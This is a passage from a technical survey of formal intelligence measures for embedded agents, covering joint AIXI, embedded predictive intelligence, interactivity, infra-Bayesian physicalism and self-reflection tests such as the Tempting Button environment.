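where the sum runs over all hypotheses ν. The weight w(ν | h a) is the prior weight of ν multiplied by the probability that ν gave to the history and the action together, divided by the total for all hypotheses. Joint AIXI chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under this distribution.

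Unlike AIXI, joint AIXI treats its own action as evidence about the environment when it calculates that action's expected reward. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. Under one, the agent presses a button with probability 0.9, and pressing it brings a reward of 1. Under the other, the agent presses the button with probability 0.1, and pressing it brings no reward. AIXI would expect a reward of 0.5 from pressing. Joint AIXI counts the press as evidence for the first hypothesis, raises its probability to 0.9, and so expects a reward of 0.9. Wyeth and Hutter identify this as a form of evidential decision theory and add that it is arguably short-sighted, because it ignores the actions the agent intends to take later.

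### An environment that copies the action

A Bayesian predictor normally learns the truth if one of its hypotheses is true. This guarantee does not cover joint AIXI, because its actions are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so no hypothesis generates the history it will see. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, as if an adversary chose the actions.

In their simple test, the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives a reward equal to its choice, with no other observation. A person would notice the rule within a few rounds. But Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane had shown in 2011 that the universal distribution can fail to learn that every second bit of a sequence copies the one before it. They used the distribution's own predictions to choose the bits that aren't copies, and the resulting sequence is not computable.

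If the free bits are actions and the copies are rewards, joint AIXI's distribution gives the right reward a probability clearly below 1 infinitely often, so the probability of the whole sequence of rewards, given the actions, falls towards 0. For example, a hundred predictions that each gave the right reward a probability of 0.9 would alone reduce the total to about 0.00003. AIXI's own distribution avoids this problem because it includes the copying environment as a hypothesis. If that hypothesis has a weight of 1/1,000, the probability of the correct rewards never falls below 1/1,000, whatever the agent does.

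Normalising the universal distribution solves the problem. The distribution allows for the possibility that no further symbol arrives, so its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Normalisation divides each probability by their sum, so that they add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised distribution learns every deterministic environment, even if an adversary chooses the actions.

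Together, the two results show that without normalisation, an adversary can make joint AIXI keep expecting the interaction to stop, but can't make it keep expecting the wrong reward. The normalised distribution always learns the copying rule, so the original must eventually give almost no probability to the wrong reward. At the steps where the original still predicts badly, the missing probability is on nothing further arriving. For example, if the original gives the right reward 0.6 and the wrong one 0.001, the remaining 0.399 is the probability that nothing further arrives, and normalisation raises the 0.6 to 0.998.

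Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that cause this failure, so they have not shown that the agent itself behaves badly. They also leave open whether the normalised distribution can learn environments with random outcomes, though they suspect it can't.

Kusum shows that a reflective oracle removes this difficulty. For the copying rule, the proof uses a hypothesis that predicts a copy at every second bit and matches the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. A reflective predictor includes this hypothesis because machines with the oracle can compute its forecasts, while an ordinary universal predictor's forecasts are too hard to compute for it to include such a hypothesis. The predictor's total log loss exceeds that of the hypothesis by at most the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis, plus a constant, and the two differ only at the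 copied bits. If this bound is 20 bits, the predictor gives the correct copy a probability of 1/2 or less at most 20 times, however an adversary chooses the other bits. Kusum extends the result to rules that give only probabilities, or only a range of probabilities. The question about random outcomes remains open for the ordinary predictor.

Joint AIXI includes the agent's own actions in the sequence that its hypotheses explain. The agent still chooses those actions by an uncomputable maximisation outside that sequence, and nothing in the world can interrupt that maximisation. Like reflective AIXI, Joint AIXI is an ideal agent and not a way to score other agents.

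### A universe that contains the agent

Joint AIXI's failure depends on histories that none of its hypotheses can generate. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) also have the agent predict actions and percepts together, but use a reflective oracle to ensure that a true hypothesis is available. The paper mainly concerns worlds with several learning agents. Standard reinforcement learning improves a policy using past experience, which becomes outdated as the other agents learn. To predict the others, an agent must also account for their predictions of it.

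These agents have beliefs about universes. A universe describes how the agent and everything around it develop together, including the agent's learning and that of any other agents. The agent is therefore uncertain about its own future behaviour in the same way as it is about the weather. Self-AIXI, an earlier agent, also predicted its own policy, but it treated its policy and its environment as independent. In a universe the two can be related, so an agent that learns about one can also learn about the other.

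In an embedded best response, the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected reward according to its beliefs about the whole universe, including what its own action implies about others. This again follows evidential decision theory. The clearest case is the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against an identical copy. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Let q be the agent's probability that the other player will make the same choice. Cooperating has an expected reward of 3q and defecting has one of q + 5(1 − q), so the agent cooperates if q is above 5/7. For an exact copy, q is 1, so the agent expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

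An agent that follows causal decision theory treats the other player's choice as fixed, and whatever that choice is, defecting gives the agent a higher payoff. The agents in *Reflective Oracles* reason this way, so they play Nash equilibria and would defect against copies of themselves. A reflective oracle lets agents predict each other, but it doesn't determine how they should use those predictions.

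This can matter even when agents are not exact copies. Meulemans and colleagues mention AI systems built from the same base model, organisms that share genes, and agents that independently reach similar solutions to a task. They argue that the universal prior already gives more weight to universes with such similarities. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe an agent. Describing two unrelated agents then takes about 2,000 bits, while describing two near-copies might take only 1,050. All else being equal, the universe with the near-copies gets 2^950 times the weight. They prove that under a universal prior over universes, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

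### The grain of truth

The convergence guarantee requires a grain of truth, meaning that the agent must give some weight to the hypothesis that describes the true universe, with the agent in it. The agent's predictions then converge to the true probabilities, even if the universe is not stable or repetitive. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that agents with a grain of truth come to play approximate subjective embedded equilibria, in which each agent's policy is close to a best response to its own beliefs about the universe.

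This condition is hard to meet because the agent's beliefs determine its actions, and its actions are part of the universe that the beliefs have to describe. Adding hypotheses therefore changes which hypotheses the agent needs. Meulemans and colleagues meet the condition with a reflective oracle and a universal prior over a class that includes all computable universes.

A subjective equilibrium is limited because an agent in one can keep false beliefs about actions it never takes. Suppose an agent plays repeatedly against a program that always cooperates, but believes the program would copy its move. It cooperates and gets 3 each time, as it expected. Defecting would earn 5, but the agent never tries it, so nothing corrects the belief. Meulemans and colleagues define a stricter equilibrium based on the true similarities between agents, but their guarantee for learning agents applies to the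 subjective one.

The agents in Meulemans and colleagues' theory are more fully embedded than reflective AIXI, because each has to learn about itself as part of the universe. They are still idealised, since they have unlimited computation and use an oracle. For an agent without an oracle, the grain of truth is the assumption most likely to fail. Demski and Garrabrant list its absence among the basic problems of embedded agents, since an agent cannot hold a complete model of a world that includes itself. The theory is therefore a standard for ideal agents and the equilibria they reach. Meulemans and colleagues also see it as a model of current systems built on foundation models, which also learn to predict both actions and percepts.

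### An automaton inside a universal computer

The three proposals so far give the agent enough computing power to handle its world. *The World Is Bigger!* instead starts from the idea that any agent is smaller than its world and can never learn it completely. The environment simulates the agent as an automaton, a machine with finitely many internal states. The environment can run any algorithm and follows the same local rule everywhere, as in the Game of Life.

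Some of the environment's cells hold the automaton's internal state, others its inputs and others its outputs. Two functions take the current input and internal state. The first gives the next internal state, and the second gives the output. In reinforcement learning, the first would correspond to the learning rule and the second to the policy.

The central result is that the automaton is equivalent to an agent with memory acting in a partially observable Markov decision process if, over some number of environment steps k, the automaton's internal state depends only on itself and its inputs. Such a process is reinforcement learning's standard model of a world whose state the agent sees only in part. Here the hidden state is the state of the whole environment, which has infinitely many possible states.

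The condition becomes more demanding as k grows. In Life, the state of a 10 by 10 square after one step depends on the 44 cells around it, and its state after two steps depends on the surrounding 96. If the environment takes 100 steps to simulate one step of the automaton, the inputs must cover 44,000 cells. An automaton with a small camera would not meet the condition, because a glider could reach its interior from a direction the camera doesn't cover.

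### What the equivalence implies

The equivalence shows that reinforcement learning can describe at least some embedded agents, though critics of the dualistic model sometimes suggest that it cannot describe any. It can even describe an agent's death. If a glider enters through the input cells and wrecks the automaton, the function that gives the next internal state maps a working state to debris. The policy, with its memory, then includes the rule that no useful output ever follows this input.

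But the description is very easy to satisfy. Any finite patch of Life meets the condition for k = 1 if all the cells that can affect it count as inputs, whether the patch contains a clever machine or nothing. We therefore can't use the equivalence to identify which parts of a world are agents.

The equivalence also gives up two features that a dualistic measure relies on. The Legg-Hutter measure tests every agent on the same environments, and programs with the same outputs face the same conditions. In the equivalence, the hidden state includes the automaton's own cells, so replacing the automaton changes the environment's state. This lets the description handle the Heating Up game, because the heat from the agent's processor is part of the hidden state. However, two programs with the same outputs then face different conditions.

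The agent also loses its free choice of action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, we can ask what would happen if the agent acted differently in the same state. Here the complete state already determines the output, so a different output requires either a different state or a break in the environment's rule. The same difficulty arises in Demski and Garrabrant's five-and-ten problem. Soares's objection therefore still applies, but more narrowly. Reinforcement learning can describe what an embedded agent does, but it needs something extra to compare agents or evaluate the actions they don't take.

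### Interactivity

*The World Is Bigger!* does propose a score, called interactivity, that requires no rewards or goals. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, K. Behaviour here means the sequence of an automaton's inputs and outputs. Over a chosen number of future steps,

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

where the second term is the length of the shortest program that produces the future when it is given the past. The score is high if the agent's behaviour is complex but its past makes it predictable. The following illustrative figures are for the next 1,000 bits of an automaton's behaviour.

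| Behaviour | Complexity | Complexity given the past | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same bit every time | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Fair coin tosses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A complicated pattern that builds on the past | 600 | 100 | 500 |
| A loop of 1,000 random bits that has already played once | 1,000 | 20 | 980 |

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest interactivity an automaton can reach grows with its capacity. This maximum can't exceed the capacity by more than a constant, and a larger automaton can achieve higher interactivity than a smaller one by simulating it and searching for the best next output. They propose that interactivity measures an agent's ability to keep adapting, and call this a thesis because it is speculative.

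The last row of the table is a problem for the thesis because a looping recording learns nothing, yet it scores almost as high as its memory allows. The formula rewards any long string that appears in both the past and the future, whether or not the agent used its experience to produce it. The score can also be low for an agent that has found the best solution to an easy task and keeps repeating it.

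The practical version of the score largely avoids the problem with recordings. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so Lewandowski and colleagues instead use the errors of the agent's own predictor. They take a frozen copy of the predictor and a copy that keeps learning, add up each one's squared errors over the next few steps, and subtract the learning copy's total from the frozen copy's. If the totals are 1 and 4 respectively, the interactivity is 3. Once a predictor has learned a recording perfectly, more learning can't reduce its errors, so the recording scores 0. The agent can keep its score up only by continually doing things that its predictor can't yet predict but can quickly learn to.

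### Linear and nonlinear networks

Lewandowski and colleagues turned this version into a test for learning algorithms. The agent has no outside environment and observes only its own actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers. A policy network turns the last action into the next one, and a linear predictor forecasts future actions. At every step, the agent plans 10 actions ahead, calculates the gap between the frozen and learning predictors' errors, and adjusts its policy to widen that gap. It then takes one real action, from which the predictor learns.

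The experiments compared two kinds of policy network with up to four layers. One kind had only linear layers, and the other used ReLU units, which are common nonlinear components that output 0 whenever their input is negative. The ReLU networks soon failed to sustain their interactivity, and their actions had no predictable structure. The linear networks sustained theirs with actions that resembled a changing wave, which a fixed linear predictor could follow only briefly. Making the linear networks wider helped a little, and making them deeper helped a lot, though it also made their behaviour oscillate more.

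A stack of linear layers can compute only a linear function, so the extra layers did not let the policy represent anything new. Lewandowski and colleagues think the layers let the policy change its function faster. The result is interesting because nonlinear networks can represent far more, but the researchers acknowledge that unstable training could explain some of the difference. Each adjustment passes through 10 planned steps of up to four layers each, which is like training a network up to 40 layers deep.

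The experiments also did not embed the agents in their environments. The networks ran on ordinary computers, no simulated world could damage them, and the agents observed only their own actions. The experiments test whether an algorithm can keep learning with limited capacity, as an embedded agent would need to, but they give no evidence of how it would perform in a world that can alter its code.

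## Physicalist intelligence, 2021 onward

Reflective AIXI and joint AIXI model the world as a sequence of actions and observations. In late 2021 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory in which the agent's hypotheses describe the physical world and the agent must locate itself within it. The theory includes a measure of intelligence. Kosoy's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) contains part of the proofs.

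### The cost of bridge rules

A hypothesis is useful to AIXI only if it predicts what AIXI will observe. The laws of physics alone do not do this, because they describe fields and particles, while a robot receives pixel values. A usable hypothesis also needs bridge rules, which locate the agent in the world and translate between physical quantities and the agent's inputs and outputs. In the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy told Filan that physicists' theories are simple and elegant, but the translation from quantum fields to what a camera sees is "something monstrous". She and Appel think that specifying this translation probably takes more bits than specifying the laws.

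The universal prior favours short programs because the world seems to follow simple laws. If every usable hypothesis is long, this no longer justifies how AIXI applies the prior. Kosoy and Appel add that such an agent initially assigns about the same probability to being a random clump of dust as to being a robot, since locating either takes roughly the same number of bits.

Kosoy and Appel argue that the extra bits may slow practical learners far more than an ideal predictor, which needs only a limited number of errors to learn them. In their example, an agent gets a reward only for entering the right password. A 20-bit password adds only 20 bits to the hypothesis, but finding it can take about a million attempts. Learning time can therefore grow much faster than description length, although the example does not show that bridge rules are as hard to learn as passwords. Kosoy and Appel had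 also not yet proved that their own agents learn faster.

### Towels and origins

Bridge rules also give the observer a special place in the world. Suppose somebody throws a towel over a robot's camera and every pixel turns black. A dualistic agent may take seriously the hypothesis that physics is normal until all its pixels are black, and that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, then doubles. "All pixels are black" is a simple condition on the agent's inputs. If the exception takes 20 extra bits, the hypothesis has about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics, and nothing the agent sees before the towel lands can reduce that ratio. In physical terms, though, the exception is very contrived, because it has to single out one camera in the universe.

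A dualistic agent also cannot reason about its own origin. Each of its hypotheses already includes an agent receiving inputs, so the agent's existence cannot favour one hypothesis over another. People, by contrast, count the theory of evolution as better supported because it explains why they exist, and they use the same theory to predict that bacteria will become resistant to antibiotics.

Kosoy and Appel also worry that a superintelligence in some hypothetical universe could simulate the agent's surroundings and arrange the simulation so that its bridge rules are very short. If the shorter rules save 500 bits, the universal prior favours the simulation by a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰. The agent might then become certain that it is in the simulation and take an irreversible action that suits the simulator.

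Kosoy told Filan that Orseau and Ring's 2012 paper had tried to account for such problems. She said that their solution had its own problems, that they did little to follow it up, and that it "did not really take off".

### Sets of distributions

A Bayesian agent has a single probability distribution, while an infra-Bayesian agent has a set of them and no view about which is right. Decision theorists call this Knightian uncertainty. The infra-Bayesian agent judges each option by its worst expected result across the set.

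Suppose an agent believes only that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.7. It can accept a gamble that costs 1 on heads and nothing on tails, or pay 0.65 for certain. The gamble's expected loss is 0.7 in the worst case, so the agent pays. A Bayesian who assigned heads a probability of 0.55, the middle of the range, would gamble.

The sets let an agent learn about a world it can't fully describe. In Kosoy's example, the even-numbered bits of a sequence follow a rule, and the odd-numbered bits behave in a way the agent has never considered. A Bayesian agent that treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses may never learn the rule, because the odd bits distort the weights of all its hypotheses. An agent whose hypothesis leaves the odd bits open can still learn it. Embedded agents can never fully describe the world that contains them, because they are smaller than it.

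An infra-Bayesian agent supposes that something happens by keeping only the members of its set that give no probability to the alternatives. For technical reasons, these sets also contain measures whose probabilities add up to less than 1.

### Beliefs about computations and physics together

A physicalist hypothesis has two parts. One is a space Φ of possible physical histories, described in whatever terms suit the hypothesis, such as tennis balls, atoms or quantum fields. The other is a belief Θ, a set of distributions over pairs (y, x), where y is a list with an output for every program the agent might care about and x is a physical history. Γ is the set of all such lists.

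Most of these lists contain mathematical errors, but the agent does not know which ones. Each list includes an output even for a program that runs forever, which is harmless because nothing the agent could observe would contradict that output.

The agent can therefore be uncertain about mathematics and physics at once. For example, when someone starts a long calculation on a laptop, the agent doesn't know the result or what number will appear on the screen, but it knows that the two will match.

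### Which programs the world runs

In Kosoy and Appel's theory, the world runs a program to the extent that the world would look different if the program's output were different. For example, whether a program outputs 0 or 1 might affect the colour of a lamp.

| Lamp | Probability if the output is 0 | Probability if the output is 1 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
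| Green | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Off | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Here it is (0.7 + 0.7 + 0)/2, or 0.7. The distributions overlap by the remaining 0.3. Kosoy and Appel prove that if the agent knows nothing about the output itself, the probability that the world does not run the program is at most this overlap.

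The result comes from an operation called the bridge transform, which adds a third item, α, to each pair (y, x). α is the set of output lists that the physical history does not distinguish. If all the lists in α give the same output for a program, the world runs that program. In the example, α is {0} or {1} if the program runs and {0, 1} if it does not.

A distribution over these triples belongs to the transformed belief if it meets two conditions. First, the list y must always be in α. Second, Θ must still allow what remains after one rewrites the outputs in any way, leaves the physics unchanged and discards the cases where the new list is not in α.

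Let w be the probability that the lamp is red and the program is not running. Since α is then {0, 1}, we can rewrite the output as either 0 or 1 without discarding anything. Θ must therefore allow a red lamp with probability w under both outputs, so w cannot exceed 0.1. The same limit applies when the lamp is green and when it is off, so the three probabilities sum to at most 0.3.

The transform gives only an upper limit because a more detailed description of the same world may include differences that the current one leaves out. For example, two outputs might lead to the same colour but slightly different lamp temperatures. An agent can therefore be certain that a program is running, but it can never be certain that the program isn't running.

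The construction needs sets of distributions. An agent that uses ordinary probabilities and is sure that 2 + 2 is 4 cannot consider how the world would look if the answer were 5. For such an agent, Kosoy says, the transform implies that more or less every program is always running.

This raises doubt about whether there is an objective fact about which programs run. If a hypothesis treats a mathematical fact as settled, the transform counts that fact as recorded in the world, so which programs run seems to depend on what the agent believes. Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent is part of the world, so once the agent has learned the fact, the world does record it. They present this as a possible answer and leave open whether two physicalist agents would have to agree on which programs run.

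### How the agent finds itself

A physicalist agent obtains a copy of its own source code through a technique called quining, and uses it to look for itself in each hypothesis. Suppose the agent will enter a room and raise its left or right hand. If the state of the world under a hypothesis depends on what the code outputs for the input "red room", that hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

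No hypothesis then needs a bridge rule, but the information in the bridge rules is still present. Kosoy and Appel point out that translating physicalist beliefs into an ordinary prior over observations would require the agent's source code. The physicalist agent has that code, whereas AIXI has none because it is uncomputable.

The towel also stops mattering, because a hypothesis in which physics changes when the agent sees only black now needs extra bits roughly equal to the complexity of the agent's own code. The agent can also learn from the fact that it exists, because hypotheses in which the world never runs its code have no bearing on what it should do. Simulators can still try to deceive the agent, but they no longer have the advantage of short bridge rules.

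The number of copies of an agent makes no difference. Kosoy defended this to Filan by asking what would count as two copies of an AI. Two servers in separate rooms might, but it is less clear whether one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors would. She concludes that there is no such thing as the number of copies. A world may still run the agent on two different inputs, such as a red room and a green room.

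As a check, Kosoy and Appel applied the theory to worlds with a boundary between agent and environment. They proved that each policy of a selfish agent has the same loss there as in the dualistic model. But the two losses can differ if the environment simulates the agent in situations that never arise, because a selfish physicalist agent counts those simulations as its own experiences.

### Value placed on computations

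The loss function L, which the agent tries to keep low, depends on y and α, which describe what computations output and which ones the world runs. L cannot depend directly on the physical history, because that would require a rule for finding things such as diamonds in each hypothesis's own physics, and that rule would be another bridge rule.

A selfish agent cares about the inputs on which the world runs its code. An agent that wants diamonds needs a theory of physics that defines diamond, and it wants the world to run simulations of that physics that contain diamonds. Kosoy accepts the consequence that a simulated diamond is worth as much as a real one. This approach settles the ontology identification problem by stipulation, which anyone who thinks a simulated diamond isn't a diamond will reject.

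### The score

To evaluate a policy π for an agent with code G, one starts from a prior ζ, which gives each hypothesis a probability. One applies the bridge transform to every hypothesis, drops the physical histories, mixes the results, weighted by their probabilities under ζ, and keeps only the possibilities in which the code's outputs match π. The policy's loss, L_pol(G, π, ζ), is the largest expected loss over the remaining possibilities.

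The outputs have to match only on histories that the agent has really lived through, with the world running the code at every earlier step, and only while the computer it uses for experiments works correctly. The first condition is there because somebody might run the code with false memories, and an agent that also took responsibility for those runs could never trust its memory enough to learn. This approach departs from the updateless decision theory that Kosoy used in 2014.

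The physicalist intelligence of G is

g(G | ξ; ζ, L) = −log Pr[ L_pol(G, π, ζ) ≤ L_pol(G, G\*, ζ) ]

where G\* is the policy that G actually carries out and π is a policy drawn at random from a baseline distribution ξ. The probability is the chance that a random policy would do at least as well as the agent's own. If one baseline policy in 1,024 does at least as well, the score is 10 bits, taking logarithms to base 2. If half of them do, it is 1 bit. If all of them do, it is 0.

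The choice of baseline can greatly change the score. Suppose an agent has two actions, and its goal requires it to do nothing for 20 steps. If ξ gives all policies equal weight, a policy drawn from it has about a one in a million chance of doing nothing throughout, so a program that does nothing scores 20 bits. If ξ gives simple policies more weight, with a weight of 1/8 on "always do nothing", the same program scores at most 3 bits. Kosoy and Appel recommend simplicity priors for both ξ and ζ.

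### Why there is no physicalist AIXI

The Legg-Hutter measure has a best agent, AIXI, but physicalist intelligence has no obvious equivalent. A perfect score would be infinite, which would require a random policy to have zero probability of doing as well as the agent's. No computable policy can meet this requirement, because a simplicity prior gives every computable policy some weight, so the random policy could be the agent's own.

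An uncomputable agent like AIXI has no score, because it has no code for the world to run. Kosoy and Appel considered extending the definition to agents with a separate program for every length of input. The best such agent would have to follow the policy that is optimal for an agent with exactly its code. Changing the code to improve the policy also changes which policy is optimal, and they saw no obvious reason why this process should end.

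They expected that extending the theory to an unlimited number of steps would allow agents with arbitrarily high finite scores. Such an agent would obtain its own code by quining, then search through policies until it found one whose loss was within some small ε of the lowest possible. A smaller ε leaves fewer policies that do as well, so the score rises. They left a proof that the score is unbounded for future work.

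High scores also require long programs. The score can't exceed the negative logarithm of the weight that ξ gives to the agent's policy. Under a universal prior, this bound is roughly the length of the policy's shortest description, so an agent whose policy has a 1,000-bit description can't score much above 1,000 bits.

### A rank instead of an expected utility

| | Space-time embedded intelligence | Physicalist intelligence |
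|---|---|---|
| What gets the score | An initial program of at most L bits | A source code |
| The score | Expected utility, from 0 to 1 | How rarely a baseline policy does at least as well, in bits |
| What has value | States of the agent or the world | Computations that the world runs, and their outputs |
| Beliefs about the world | One distribution, ρ | Sets of distributions, with a prior over them |
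| What the evaluator must supply | The world model, utility function, horizon weights and length limit | The baseline, the prior and the loss function |
| Score when every outcome is equally good | The same for all programs, up to the maximum | 0 for all programs |

The last row shows an advantage of ranking. A trivial program with an easy goal is ranked against all the other policies that reach the goal, and when the baseline is a simplicity prior, these include simple policies with considerable weight. Kosoy had earlier addressed this degeneracy problem by having the agent read its goal from storage.

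The ranking also discards information that a designer may want. The 2012 measure compares one program with another, and in the earlier two-bit world it ranks a heart with a shield above a bare heart. The physicalist measure compares a program's choices with other choices the same code might have made. Neither heart computes a policy, so there are no choices to rank, and the physicalist measure gives no reason to prefer the shield.

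The physicalist agent is also less exposed to its world than the initial program in the 2012 measure, which the world can turn into anything. In Kosoy and Appel's theory, G is a fixed program that takes a history of actions and observations as input. If a rock alters the robot's code, the world stops computing G, and the altered program is no longer the agent being evaluated. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a later account of the theory, states that formal guarantees still require assumptions such as an uncorrupted memory.

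### The monotonicity principle

The bridge transform never rules out that a program is running. A physicalist agent judges by the worst case, so if it prefers that a program not run, it always assumes the program is running somewhere, whatever it does. That preference can't usefully guide its actions, so its loss function might as well never increase when the world runs more programs. Kosoy and Appel call this requirement the monotonicity principle.

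For a selfish agent, it makes death the worst possible outcome, and extra copies never make the outcome worse. For example, their own loss function for such an agent scores each life that the world computes, assigns the worst continuation to any computation that stops early, and then counts only the best-off copy. Suppose a happy life has a loss of 0 and a miserable one a loss of 1. An agent that dies after a happy youth gets a loss of 1, as if the rest of its life had been miserable. An agent with one happy copy and one miserable copy gets a loss of 0.

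The principle creates a similar problem for an agent that cares about others. The agent must treat the destruction of everything it values as the worst outcome, and it can never judge that adding another world makes things worse, however much suffering that world contains. Most people think some lives and some worlds are worse than nothing, so the principle seems to exclude ordinary human preferences.

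Kosoy and Appel offered four responses, ranked from most to least plausible. The first was that perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but humans are not perfect physicalists, since nothing in their evolution required it. The second was that the formalism is wrong. They knew a simple way to avoid the principle, but expected it to interfere with learning. The third was that no agent can be sure what follows its own death, so a preference for death over misery might really be a belief in some kind of afterlife. The fourth was to accept the odd consequences.

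The afterlife response is weak, because people who firmly expect nothing after death can still prefer death to torture. The first response may be true of humans, but accepting it would mean that the measure can't score any agent with preferences like ours.

Kosoy and Appel also asked how much harm the principle would do in an AI that had learned its user's values. They expected the AI to choose badly only in unusual cases, such as when the options are the end of everything and something worse. In another such case, an AI that creates a separate world for each of several users might overlook atrocities against Bob in Alice's world. About a year later, Kosoy still considered the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and said every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange.

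### The version of 2025

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, published on 2 April 2025, presents a revision by Kosoy that removes the principle and replaces the original bridge transform with a "conservative" one. The new transform starts from the old result but keeps only the distributions in which the world runs as little as possible, plus the variants produced by rewriting outputs the world does not record. A program now runs only if the hypothesis contains a reason why it must.

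In the lamp example, the old transform allowed any probability from 0 to 0.3 that the program is not running, while the new one gives 0.3. An agent can therefore believe that a program isn't running and prefer that it not run. The loss function can now assign a higher loss to misery than to death, and a selfish agent with several copies no longer has to judge its situation by the luckiest of them. The formula for physicalist intelligence can stay the same, with L_pol using the new transform.

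The revised theory still does not allow an agent to know the result of a computation that the world has not run. If a hypothesis assigns certainty to 7 × 9 being 63, something in the world must depend on that fact. Mixtures of valid hypotheses are also valid, as are the beliefs that two valid hypotheses share.

The drawback of the conservative transform is that narrowing a belief can add possibilities. Suppose a program outputs 1 or 2, and there is only one possible physical history. If the agent knows nothing about the output, the transform implies that the program is not running, since the history is the same either way. If the agent then becomes certain that the output is 1, the transform implies that the program is running, a possibility it previously excluded. Under the original transform, a narrower belief always gives a narrower result.

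Kosoy notes that an agent can learn that a program is running but still can't confidently learn that one is not, which limits what anyone can prove about the agent's performance. She also uses quantum mechanics as a test of the theory, but several proofs in that work relied on monotonicity, and nobody has yet established whether the results hold without it.

According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, the biggest remaining gap is the lack of a learning theory. Such a theory would include proofs of how close a physicalist agent comes to the best possible performance. Kosoy has sketched a definition of learning for an agent with three parts: a simulator that runs computational experiments, a learner that uses them to write a program, and a controller that runs the program in the outside world. The sketch resembles her child and adult of 2014 and makes a similar concession. It ignores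 the side effects of the simulator's computations, because an agent that had to account for them could not experiment freely enough to learn. Guarantees of this kind would therefore not cover a machine that overheats while it computes, as in Soares's game.

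## What self-evaluation is claimed to add, 2021 to 2026

A physicalist agent uses its own source code to work out where it is in the world. Other researchers have tied intelligence more closely to self-evaluation, meaning an agent's own assessment of its policy, code or learning, rather than a score someone computes from outside. The Gödel machine and Hibbard's self-modeling agent evaluate themselves to choose a rewrite or an action. The claims in four proposals since 2021 are more general, ranging from the modest idea that self-prediction can replace planning to the view that a system without self-monitoring isn't intelligent at all.

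### Environments that simulate the agent

In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) give the environment the agent's policy as well as the history. Such an extended environment can simulate the agent in situations that have not occurred and base the reward on what the agent would have done. They compare it to an obstacle course that has no button, but where spikes appear if you would have stepped on one.

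Their score is the Legg-Hutter measure with a larger set of environments:

Υ_ext(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable extended environments μ in which every computable agent's total reward is between −1 and 1. The definition covers only computable agents because the environment simulates the agent by running its program.

Alexander and colleagues argue by analogy that a high score requires self-reflection. They describe a game whose rules depend on the contents of a box. Players may look inside without penalty, so those who look have an advantage. In an extended environment, the rules depend on the player instead of the box, so a player should gain by examining itself. They do not prove that every agent with a high score must reflect on itself.

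They do prove that the new score can separate agents that the Legg-Hutter measure cannot. One agent always chooses action a. Another does the same, except that it would choose b if its history showed that it had already chosen b once. It never chooses b a first time, so the two agents behave identically in every ordinary environment. An extended environment can simulate each agent with a history that includes b, and give a reward of 1 only if the agent would choose a there. The agents' overall scores also differ if the reference machine gives this environment nearly all the weight.

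Extended environments capture one feature of embedded agents: others can run a copy of an agent's program to find out what it would do. In Newcomb's problem, the environment can simulate the agent to decide how to fill the boxes, which makes taking one box clearly the best strategy. But the simulation does not alter the real agent, and nothing in the environment can damage it. The environments used in the score must also treat all programs that implement the same policy alike, so they cannot represent Soares's Heating Up game, where programs with the same outputs get different results.

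### A button that is better left alone

In an environment called Tempting Button, each room has a button with probability 1/4. If there is a button, the agent gets a reward of 1 for pressing it and −1 for leaving it alone. If there isn't, the agent's action makes no difference. Instead, the environment simulates what the agent would have done if it had seen a button, and gives it −1 if it would have pressed the button and 1 if it would not.

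The average per room is ¼ − ¾, or −0.5, for an agent that always presses and 0.5 for one that never presses. In general, it is 0.5 − p for an agent that presses with probability p. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 steps, five times each. The other rows in the table are simple calculations for comparison.

| Agent | Average reward per step |
|---|---|
| Never presses | 0.5 |
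| Tosses a coin | 0 |
| PPO | −0.242 |
| Q-learning | −0.449 |
| DQN | −0.467 |
| A2C | −0.498 |
| Always presses | −0.5 |

All four algorithms did worse than a coin toss. They learn which action gives the most reward in each kind of room, and in rooms with a button, that action is pressing it. Nothing they do in the other rooms affects the reward there, so nothing leads them to connect the penalties in those rooms with pressing the button.

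The result shows a weakness in these algorithms, but not that an agent needs self-reflection to do well. A program that never presses anything gets the best possible score without knowing anything about itself. A high average over many environments would be harder to get by luck, which is why the proposed score covers all of them.

An agent that doesn't introspect could still discover the rule, although Alexander and colleagues say it seems to have no way of doing so. If an agent leaves every button alone for a hundred rooms, its reward in the rooms without buttons changes from −1 to 1. A learner that looks for patterns across its whole history could find this connection in the same way as it would learn anything else about its environment.

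### A check that leaves real decisions unchanged

Alexander and colleagues also tested a simple self-reflective addition, which they call the reality check. The modified agent checks whether it would have taken each action recorded in its history. If so, it acts as before. Otherwise, it repeats its first action forever. Orseau and Ring had used the same comparison to detect false memories.

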